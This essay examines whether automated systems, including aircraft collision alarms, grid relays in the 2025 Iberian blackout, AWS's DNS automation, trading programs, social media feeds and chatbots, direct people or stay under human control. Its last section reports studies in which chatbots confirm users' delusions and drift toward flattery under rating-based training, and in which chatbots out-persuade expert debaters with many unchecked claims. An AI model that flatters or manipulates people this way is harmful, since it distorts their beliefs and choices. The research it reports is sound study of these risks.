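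Engineers set the system's goal by assigning penalties to collisions and alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert. The system will then alert whenever doing so reduces the chance of collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If engineers raise the collision penalty to 100,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000, and crews will get many more needless alarms, which may lead them to ignore the real ones. Engineers therefore decide how many false alarms a prevented collision is worth, even though they don't write down what to do in each situation.

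ICAO's standards for the new system took effect in November 2022. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* covers ACAS Xa, for large airliners, and ACAS Xo, which suppresses unwanted alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways. A February 2025 regulation (European Union, 2025) requires larger turbine aeroplanes to carry either the current TCAS version or ACAS Xa. Mid-air collisions are too rare to compare the two systems using real accidents, so the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

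### The four questions

The four questions from the thermostat example, about effect, selection, override and goal, have different answers for each system.

| | Traffic signal | Live route map | Collision alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How large is its effect?** | Usually seconds or minutes of delay, for everyone at the junction | Minutes for each driver, but large shifts of traffic between roads | Less than a minute of flight, with hundreds of lives at stake |
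| **Does it select among options?** | Hardly at all on a fixed timetable; an adaptive system selects timings within set limits | It ranks routes for each driver, but need not select the overall pattern | It selects a direction and rate, and may strengthen or reverse them |
| **Is there a usable override?** | For the authority, yes; for a driver, seldom a lawful one | For drivers, yes; for residents, only through public authorities | Pilots can refuse, but the rule allows it only if complying would endanger the aircraft |
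| **Who sets its goal?** | Engineers and public authorities | Drivers choose destinations; the company chooses how to rank routes | Regulators and designers |

Of the three, the collision alarm comes closest to commanding people. Pilots must obey it at once, even if a human controller objects, and they usually have no time to check whether it is right. By Lazar's test it still looks like an instrument, because regulators and engineers decided what it should do and can change it. Everybody on board also shares its purpose. The Tupolev's crew could overrule the alarm, and doing so contributed to the collision, so being able to overrule a machine does not by itself make people safer.

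Of the three, the route map commands people least, because a driver who dislikes the suggested route can take another. Yet it fits Dyson's description best, because the traffic it helps to produce may be traffic that nobody chose. Residents of Leonia found commuters queuing outside their houses and could not opt out, though many of them may never have opened the app.

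## Can people still overrule the automation that runs infrastructure?

The owners of the automated equipment that runs power grids, data centres and stock exchanges normally keep a formal right to switch it off, but they can use that right to overrule it only if someone can act in time and would accept the consequences. A pilot who hears a collision alarm has about five seconds to respond and can still fly against its instruction. Much of the equipment that runs infrastructure leaves people less time than that.

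These two conditions can fail separately. A grid engineer may lawfully change a safety device's setting on any working day, but cannot change it in the fraction of a second before the device operates. A company may have months to leave its cloud provider, but find that leaving would cost more than all the outages it expects. Three well-documented failures, in a power grid, a cloud service and a futures market, show what people could do when they badly wanted to intervene.

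### Relays and load shedding

European grids run on alternating current at 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The large generators spin in step with one another, and the power they deliver has to match what customers draw at every moment. If a power station fails, the missing power comes at first out of the energy of the machines that are still spinning, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Until other plants respond, it falls at a rate of roughly

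df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is 50 Hz, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country loses 3 gigawatts and its machines hold 90 gigawatt-seconds. The frequency then drops by 0.83 Hz every second and passes 49 Hz after 1.2 seconds. If it drops much below 48 Hz, generators start disconnecting to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse.

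No operator can diagnose a fault and choose which towns to cut off in 1.2 seconds, so engineers leave the job to protection relays. A relay signals a circuit breaker to open when an electrical measurement stays past a preset threshold for longer than a preset delay, which may be zero. In automatic *load shedding*, relays in substations disconnect blocks of customers as the frequency falls. European Union rules from 2017 require grid operators on the continent to shed about 5 per cent of demand at 49 Hz and to reach about 45 per cent, in at least six steps, by 48 Hz. Planners decide in advance which districts lose power first. Neither the affected households nor the control-room operators can object until after the power is cut.

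Other relays protect particular pieces of equipment. An overvoltage relay at a solar plant, for example, disconnects the plant when the voltage gets high enough to damage it. The plant's owner chooses the setting, within limits set by national rules. Relays of this kind contributed heavily to the 2025 blackout in Spain.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Estimates of the number of people affected range from 47 million (Morao, 2026) to nearly 60 million (UKERC, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. In the briefing on its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel called the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

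Understanding what happened requires the concept of *reactive power*, which measures the back-and-forth flow of energy as coils and capacitors in an alternating-current grid store it and return it a hundred times a second. Coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors produce it and raise the voltage. A transmission line does both. The amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts absorption to a quarter, but the amount it produces hardly changes. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

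In the half hour before the collapse, people were still making the decisions. At 12:03 voltages and power flows in Spain began to swing about 0.6 times a second. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the grid operator Red Eléctrica, traces the swing to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. At 12:19 a slower swing followed, in which generators in Iberia swung in opposition to those in eastern Europe. Following an agreed protocol, control-room staff reconnected spare lines, cut exports to France and switched a direct-current link with France to a constant flow. The swings died away, but the first two measures reduced the current in each line, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that hold the voltage down, because the swings had briefly pulled it too low.

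From 12:22 the voltage rose and the operators began to put the reactors back, which in Spain they do by hand. They also asked for a gas-fired plant in the south that could help to steady the voltage. It needed an hour and a half to start. By 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in service, and then the automatic equipment took over:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduced output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and smaller ones by 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop panels disconnected. |
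| 12:32:57 | An overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, removing 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants connected to two substations near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:22 | Iberia fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding began. The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France opened. |
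| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected and the Iberian system collapsed. |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. The power engineer Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less current. Both effects raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them. Meanwhile, several large conventional power stations, which were required to hold the voltage down, absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

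Many of the relays disconnected plants too early. Until 12:33:18 the voltage on Spain's 400-kilovolt network stayed under 435 kilovolts, the level below which plants were supposed to remain connected. The panel found that some owners had set their relays below the legal limits, and that some of these relays had no delay to let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, also suggests that transformers had not adjusted quickly enough and the voltage inside some plants was higher than on the grid outside. If so, a relay could have measured the voltage correctly and still disconnected a plant that the grid needed. The panel could not determine what caused most of the disconnections in the last burst. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that owners told it they had no fault recordings. Red Eléctrica also has an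 interest in who is blamed, since Spain's regulator opened investigations into both it and the big generating companies in April 2026. Bialek, writing that August, knew of no results.

Load shedding worked as its designers intended but made the overvoltage worse. At 49.5 Hz it disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps moving water uphill into storage reservoirs, at 49.3 Hz it disconnected another 588 MW of pumps, and at 49 Hz it began cutting off factories and districts. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but here high voltage had caused the shortage, and each disconnection raised the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. Bialek reports, however, that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout, so even a perfect, instantaneous override by an operator would not have helped.

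Operators had spare reactors that they could connect manually, and the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But only 27 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the collapse, which didn't give them enough time. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises fast. The panel recommends that grid operators automate reactor control, which means people would give up some manual switching to keep the grid running as they want.

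People took back control after the power failed. Crews restarted hydroelectric stations without outside power, a procedure called a black start, and used them to energise small areas of the grid that they could gradually join together. They also brought in power from France and Morocco. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, several local restarts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and telephone failures at power stations and local network companies slowed the work. Modern Power Systems reports that nearly half of Spain's demand was restored by ten that night. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's transmission network at about four in the morning. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) describes how trains, traffic lights, cash machines and phone connections failed across the peninsula during the blackout.

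### Amazon's cloud, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage to other companies. Its October 2025 outage began with the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to turn a service's name into numerical addresses. AWS's database service, DynamoDB, needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change whenever AWS adds machines or machines fail, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so updates continue if one copy fails.

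The company's own account, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, explains how two of these copies came into conflict in its Northern Virginia region:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it. Unusual delays then held it up. It did not repeat the check.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
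3. The slow Enactor reached the main DynamoDB address and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations out of date. It deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, the main address therefore pointed to no machines. The deletion also left the records inconsistent, which stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan. Every component worked as programmed, but the designers had not provided for this sequence of events.

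Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 am and had restored the records by 2:25 am, but other services had failed in the meantime. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, the program tried to re-establish so many connections that they expired before it could finish, and its retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting the incoming work and restarting the program on selected machines.

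Later that morning, an automatic health check began removing working equipment from service because new servers had gone into use before their network settings arrived. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, which ended the connection errors. Most services were back to normal by 2:20 pm, though staff were still repairing some customers' data warehouses at 4 am the next day.

The outage affected people who had never dealt with AWS. The messaging service Signal failed for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones or silence. For almost three hours, AWS's customers could not open a support case. Customers who already kept copies of their data in another region could read and write there, but most such remedies have to be set up beforehand. Engineers later argued about keeping spare systems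 in several regions or leaving the public cloud altogether (InfoQ, 2025).

AWS's engineers were able to override the automation. They corrected the records by hand and, after the incident, turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until they could fix the fault. AWS calls this automation "crucial", but it could operate without it for a while. Its customers had the formal right to switch providers, but that didn't help them during the incident.

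### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, a machine has sometimes stopped other machines before people could. The best-known case is the "flash crash", when American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

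At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, passing the same contracts among themselves. High volume therefore didn't mean that there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does. Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so that the program sells 900. If the fast traders raise volume to 40,000 by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyers have appeared. In one stretch of 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose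 by only about 200. The E-Mini price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds because pending orders would have caused another sharp drop in the price. When trading resumed, there were more buyers, and the price steadied and then began to climb.

The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had stopped, as designed, when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to continue. With so few buyers and sellers left, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody expected to use, at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. This was also an override, and it was possible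 because a trade, unlike a collision, can be undone.

According to the regulators, the selling program started the chain of events, but people still dispute how much of the crash it explains. Their 2010 report did not name Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders.

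Regulators have since added more automatic limits on trading. Brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange, and the SEC has banned the placeholder quotes. Each share also has a price band. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either side of the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and it is wider near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, unless the fall comes late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020.

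Such limits can misfire too. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, many in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders then found it harder to work out what those funds were worth. Still, a halt of several minutes gives people time to look at what is happening and decide what to do, and Spain's grid operators did not have that time.

### Did any machine direct people?

All three failures show that people depend heavily on these systems, but they offer much less evidence that machines direct people. A country whose traffic lights, trains and cash machines stop when the power fails cannot do without the grid. But the load-shedding relays only disconnected customers and the Enactors only emptied an address record. Neither directed anyone's behaviour. The selling program came closest to doing so, because other traders responded to the prices it drove down, but its owner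 had set what it would sell and how fast.

On Lazar's account, an agent that cut off a person's electricity would be exercising power over them. A relay set to cut supply at 49 Hz has no more choice than a thermostat, so it seems to be a tool of the people who set it, even though they could not intervene once the frequency was falling.

But people had not chosen these outcomes in advance. The owners of Spain's power plants each set their relays to protect their own equipment, and regulators had let wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion. *Remembering the 28th of April*, from the energy-policy organisation RAP, calls the regulators' rule a choice and adds that Spain had planned to start requiring voltage support from renewables later that year. Nobody decided how these settings would behave together. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people lost control of the goal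 of keeping the power on, and nothing else gained it. Bialek expects more surprises, because software in thousands of wind, solar and battery installations now determines much of a grid's behaviour, and engineers do not yet understand well how these programs interact.

### When stopping costs too much

Someone who agrees with Dyson could answer that a machine can control people without giving orders if rejecting its output is too expensive. A sensible operator stops a system only when letting an output stand would cost more than stopping. If stopping costs £10 million, the operator will put up with an error that costs £8 million, and with another one next month if it looks like a separate accident. The operator keeps the formal right to switch the system off, but in practice the machine's output is binding whenever an error costs less than stopping. The cost of stopping also tends to rise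 as people depend more on the system, because they dismiss the staff who used to do the work and build other systems on top of it. Dependence therefore removes the check that was supposed to keep people in charge.

This argument is right that a formal power to override a system does not prove that people control it. If a bank would need two years to leave its cloud provider, its freedom to leave does not show that it is in control today. The argument also explains why a long record of non-intervention proves little. Operators may have left a system alone because they approved of its outputs or because they could not practically reject them, and the record would be the same in both cases.

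A system's outputs can bind people without the system being in control. If a city cannot afford to move a bridge, drivers must cross the river where it stands, but the bridge does not control them. For binding outputs to amount to control, the system would also have to choose among options that matter to people, and do so for a goal that people did not give it. The Planner chooses which machines handle which requests, and customers do not care about that as long as the database works. A high C may, however, give power to the company that runs the system. If customers cannot afford to leave, AWS can raise its prices or change its terms.

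The harm done by stopping an automated system also depends on how well people have prepared. Customers with a copy of their data in another region faced much less harm from a shutdown on 20 October than those without one. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommended mandatory black-start tests every three years and telephone links that keep working for 24 hours without the public network. Both measures would reduce the harm from losing the grid for a day, though neither gives anyone more legal authority over it. Such preparations cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so companies and governments may put them off, which would leave stopping as harmful as before.

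### The four questions

Applied to the equipment in these incidents, the four questions give the following answers:

| | Grid relays | AWS's DNS automation | The 2010 selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How large is its effect?** | One relay can cut off a district or a power plant; many together helped to black out two countries | Normally invisible; one empty record disrupted services for most of a day | It helped to move the price of a whole market within minutes |
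| **Does it select among options?** | No; it compares a reading with a threshold | Yes, among machines that can handle the traffic | Barely; it adjusted how much to sell by a fixed rule |
| **Is there a usable override?** | Not during a cascade; owners and regulators can change the settings beforehand | For AWS's engineers, within hours; for customers, only if they had prepared | The owner could stop it, but had minutes to notice; the exchange's automatic pause was faster |
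| **Who sets its goal?** | Plant owners, grid operators and regulators, each for a part of the grid | AWS | The mutual fund company |

The exchange's automatic pause is much like a relay. It can stop an entire market, it applies a fixed rule, and the exchange and its regulators decide what it is for. Traders cannot overrule the pause while it lasts, but it gave them back some influence over the price by delaying the other programs long enough for buyers to return.

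## How far do phones, feeds and chatbots steer what people think and do?

Feeds and chatbots can change people's opinions and may also change what they want, whereas grid relays and cloud software can disrupt people's lives but don't change what they think. A system that could choose people's goals could direct them even while they did what they wanted, so feeds and chatbots are a better test of Dyson's claim than power grids are. Researchers have run randomised experiments on thousands of feed and chatbot users.

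### How a feed ranks posts

Early social media feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, with the newest at the top. Most large platforms now order posts by how they expect each user to respond. Companies differ in the details, but the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A program collects candidate posts, often a thousand or more, from accounts the user follows and from strangers whose posts similar users liked.
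2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, share it or hide it.
3. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give each post a score.
4. It puts the highest-scoring posts first, usually with some extra rules, such as a limit on consecutive posts from one account.
5. It records what the user does, and engineers retrain the model on those records.

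With p for the predicted probabilities and w for the weights, the score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

In this invented example, a feed ranks posts only by how likely the user is to like them or reply to them. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply. A stranger's angry post about immigration has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 2, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 and the angry post scores 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, so the photo comes first. If the company raises the weight of a reply to 10, the photo scores 0.30 and the angry post 0.45. The order reverses once the weight passes 5, although neither the posts nor the user has changed.

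The model learns from users' behavior how likely they are to like or reply to a post, but people at the company decide how much each action counts. In the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like.

Retraining makes the process circular. An angry post at the top of the feed gets more replies than it would have got lower down, and the model then learns from those replies. People who want an audience also notice which posts do well and write more like them. As with Dyson's traffic map, the program measures behaviour it has helped produce. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) calls such systems algorithmic intermediaries. They connect people, as a telephone line does, but they also monitor those connections and alter them in real time.

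### Phones and self-control

People may use a feed heavily because they enjoy it, so heavy use alone does not show that the feed controls them. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to separate enjoyment from failed self-control among about 2,000 American Android users. They paid some participants to spend less time on social media, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, and still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use. They cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, though nobody paid them to use the tool.

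People who were content with their habits would have had little reason to limit themselves. The economists fitted a model of habit and temptation to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, so someone who spends 100 minutes a day on it would spend 69 if she could keep to her own plans. The figure depends on the model, and the data come from the first months of the pandemic. It also doesn't show how much ranking contributes to the problem, since people can waste an evening on messages from friends too. Still, it suggests that people choose most of their social media use but would rather do without a large part of it.

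### Experiments on political feeds

In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues published the largest early test of whether ranking changes political views. Working with Meta during the 2020 American election, they recruited more than 20,000 users each on Facebook and Instagram and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts. Their political attitudes and *affective polarisation* (hostility towards people who support the other party) did not detectably change.

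The experiment tested only what happens when people who have used a ranked feed for years stop using it, though many readers took the result as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before it began, 24 per cent had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also observe what happened when some of them switched to the ranked one.

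Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on several current issues. For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in their views. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation.

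Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by whom people followed. X's ranked feed showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Users keep seeing the accounts they follow when they return to a chronological feed, so turning the ranking off does not undo its earlier effects. If the same happens on Facebook, the Meta result is compatible with a feed that had influenced its users before the experiment began.

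This explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but these people may have reacted differently because of something no survey recorded, such as how much they like to control what they read. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely changing.

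*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before it appeared on the screen, so the researchers did not need the company's permission. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party, and flagged any post that expressed at least four of them. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and inserted more of them for others.

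In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw about 91 per cent fewer flagged posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more of them were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Two points out of a hundred is a small change in one person, though. The survey also took place the day after the experiment ended, so it does not show how long the effect lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the final survey.

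Gauthier's group found no effect on hostility between parties, but Piccardi's group did. Gauthier's group switched X's own ranking on or off, which affects many kinds of post at once, including a lot of entertainment, whereas Piccardi's group moved only the posts most likely to cause hostility. An existing algorithm can therefore leave hostility unchanged on average even though someone who set out to change it could do so.

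*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) supports that reading. It tested five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 social media users recruited in 2024. The rankings significantly affected three of the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance: polarisation, how positive people's experiences on the platform were, and how long they were active there. They had no significant effect on the other seven, which included mental health and support for partisan violence.

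### What chatbots do in ordinary use

Unlike a feed, which selects from what other people have written, a chatbot writes its own reply to each person. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The group calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. On this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered by losing that skill.

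Researchers can seldom tell a person's real values from a transcript, so the group mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

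Sharma and colleagues found signs that some harm had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted out of line with their values in 0.018 per cent. The second group included people who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. They are also approximate, because another Claude model rated the conversations. Over 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale it could still have rated many "moderate" cases as "severe", or the reverse.

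Some of the conversations closely match Dyson's description of people following instructions from computers. Users asked for complete romantic messages and received exact wording, emojis and advice on timing, such as waiting three or four hours before sending. They used the text with little or no change and came back for the next instruction. In the most common pattern of distorted beliefs, however, users took the lead by bringing suspicions or grand ideas about themselves, asking for confirmation and building on it when they got it. A chatbot that agrees with everything can do a lot of damage without steering people towards any aim of its own.

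Here too, retraining could make the problem worse. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Companies have long used such ratings to train chatbots, and a company that simply maximised them might teach its chatbot to flatter. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the rise may partly reflect a change in who sends feedback.

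### Chatbots that try to persuade

Ordinary conversations do not show how much a chatbot could change people's minds if someone told it to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well chatbots and people persuade in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

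Among the human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions 8.2 points less than the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the chatbot and see what it would have written in their place, but the debaters still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the chatbot did.

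The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the chatbots' replies to human length and speed, the coached debaters did equally well. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

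In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The sums were small, but the experiment measured actual donations rather than survey answers.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the group recontacted participants from the opinion experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The group also made a new offer of £1 to the people in the charity experiment, four and a half months on, and found no remaining effect on donations. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last. The participants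 were also paid to read and reply to strangers, whereas voters can close a political chatbot if they find it tiresome.

### Small effects on many people

In these experiments, most effects on individuals were small or short-lived. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that the main danger does not lie in effects on individuals. They define *automated influence* as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with something meant to shape their behaviour. Examples include search results, advertisements and ranked feeds. Such influence may change what people believe, what they want or which options they see, and it may serve the user's interests, someone else's or both.

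Benn and Lazar doubt that targeted advertising is much more effective on any one person than advertising has always been. They worry about what they call *stochastic manipulation*, in which each attempt has a low chance of changing a person's behaviour but many attempts together change what a group does, as in the earlier example of ten million voters.

Suppose a system reaches a fraction r of N voters and raises each one's chance of choosing candidate A over candidate B by d. Every vote that changes sides adds one to A's total and takes one from B's, so the expected change in A's lead is

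L = 2Nrd

Now suppose each of the ten million voters is equally likely to choose A or B, independently of the rest. Chance alone will give one candidate a lead, typically of around 3,000 votes (the standard deviation is √N, or 3,162). If the system reaches only one voter in ten and raises those voters' chance of choosing A by a quarter of a percentage point, A's expected lead is L = 2 × 10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.0025 = 5,000. About 2,500 people change their vote, and A's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to about 94 per cent.

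Real elections are harder to sway. Voters respond to the same news and to one another, so results vary far more than independent coin tosses would. If A were losing by 52 to 48 among ten million voters, B would lead by 400,000 votes, and moving half a percent of all voters from B to A would still leave B 300,000 ahead. Rival campaigns may also cancel out each other's efforts. Small effects give power over a population only when someone, or something in the system's design, makes them push in the same direction. A feed that moved half the voters slightly towards A and the other half equally towards B would affect each person as much as one that moved everyone towards A, but it would leave the expected result unchanged.

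The calculation also limits what the null results can prove. A simple two-group experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point change in votes at the usual level of significance. Researchers need fewer people if they know beforehand how participants intend to vote, but an experiment on 20,000 people could easily miss an effect big enough to decide a close election. The Meta experiment is good evidence that leaving the ranked feed for three months does not transform the typical user's politics, but weak evidence against small shifts. None of these experiments shows that a feed has decided an election, either. Gauthier's group measured opinions about issues, and their participants' party loyalties did not change.

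### Does this influence amount to control?

Companies lose users they annoy, which limits how far a feed can push people, just as a navigation app loses drivers if it keeps sending them the slow way. X also lets people choose a chronological feed. Someone who agrees with Dyson can reply that leaving is harder than it looks, since people's friends are on the platform and many users already fail to keep to the limits they set on their own use. Gauthier's results also suggest that switching the ranking off may not restore a person's earlier views.

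Piccardi's experiment raises a more serious problem for the idea that users' freedom to leave restrains companies. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the changes had no measurable effect on how much they used it. People leave a feed that bores or annoys them, but a change they don't notice gives them no reason to leave. A company could probably move opinions a little in the direction it chose and keep its users.

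A company that did this would have some control over public opinion, because it would be setting a goal and reliably reaching it. The evidence does not show that X had such a goal in 2023. Its ranked feed kept people more engaged, as companies normally design feeds to do. An earlier study had also found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts well before Elon Musk bought the company. The shift in opinion may have been a by-product of trying to hold users' attention. If so, X had some control over how much people used its service but only influenced their politics.

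The company can, however, change what it rewards. According to internal documents that The Washington Post reported on in 2021, Facebook at first gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like and later cut its weight to zero, without a user vote on either decision. Companies and their customers make similar choices about chatbots. In Hackenburg's experiments, the researchers told the chatbots which side to argue, and they point out that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will defend. Whether a chatbot could hold power independently of the people who instruct it depends on what holding power requires.

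### The four questions

| | Phone apps | Ranked feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How large is its effect?** | Often hours a day, part of it time that users would rather spend otherwise | Small shifts in opinion for each user, but possibly large ones in a close election | Usually slight; strong but mostly short-lived when instructed to persuade; serious in rare personal cases |
| **Does it select among options?** | Many choose which notifications to send and when | Yes, among a thousand or more posts | Yes, among countless possible replies |
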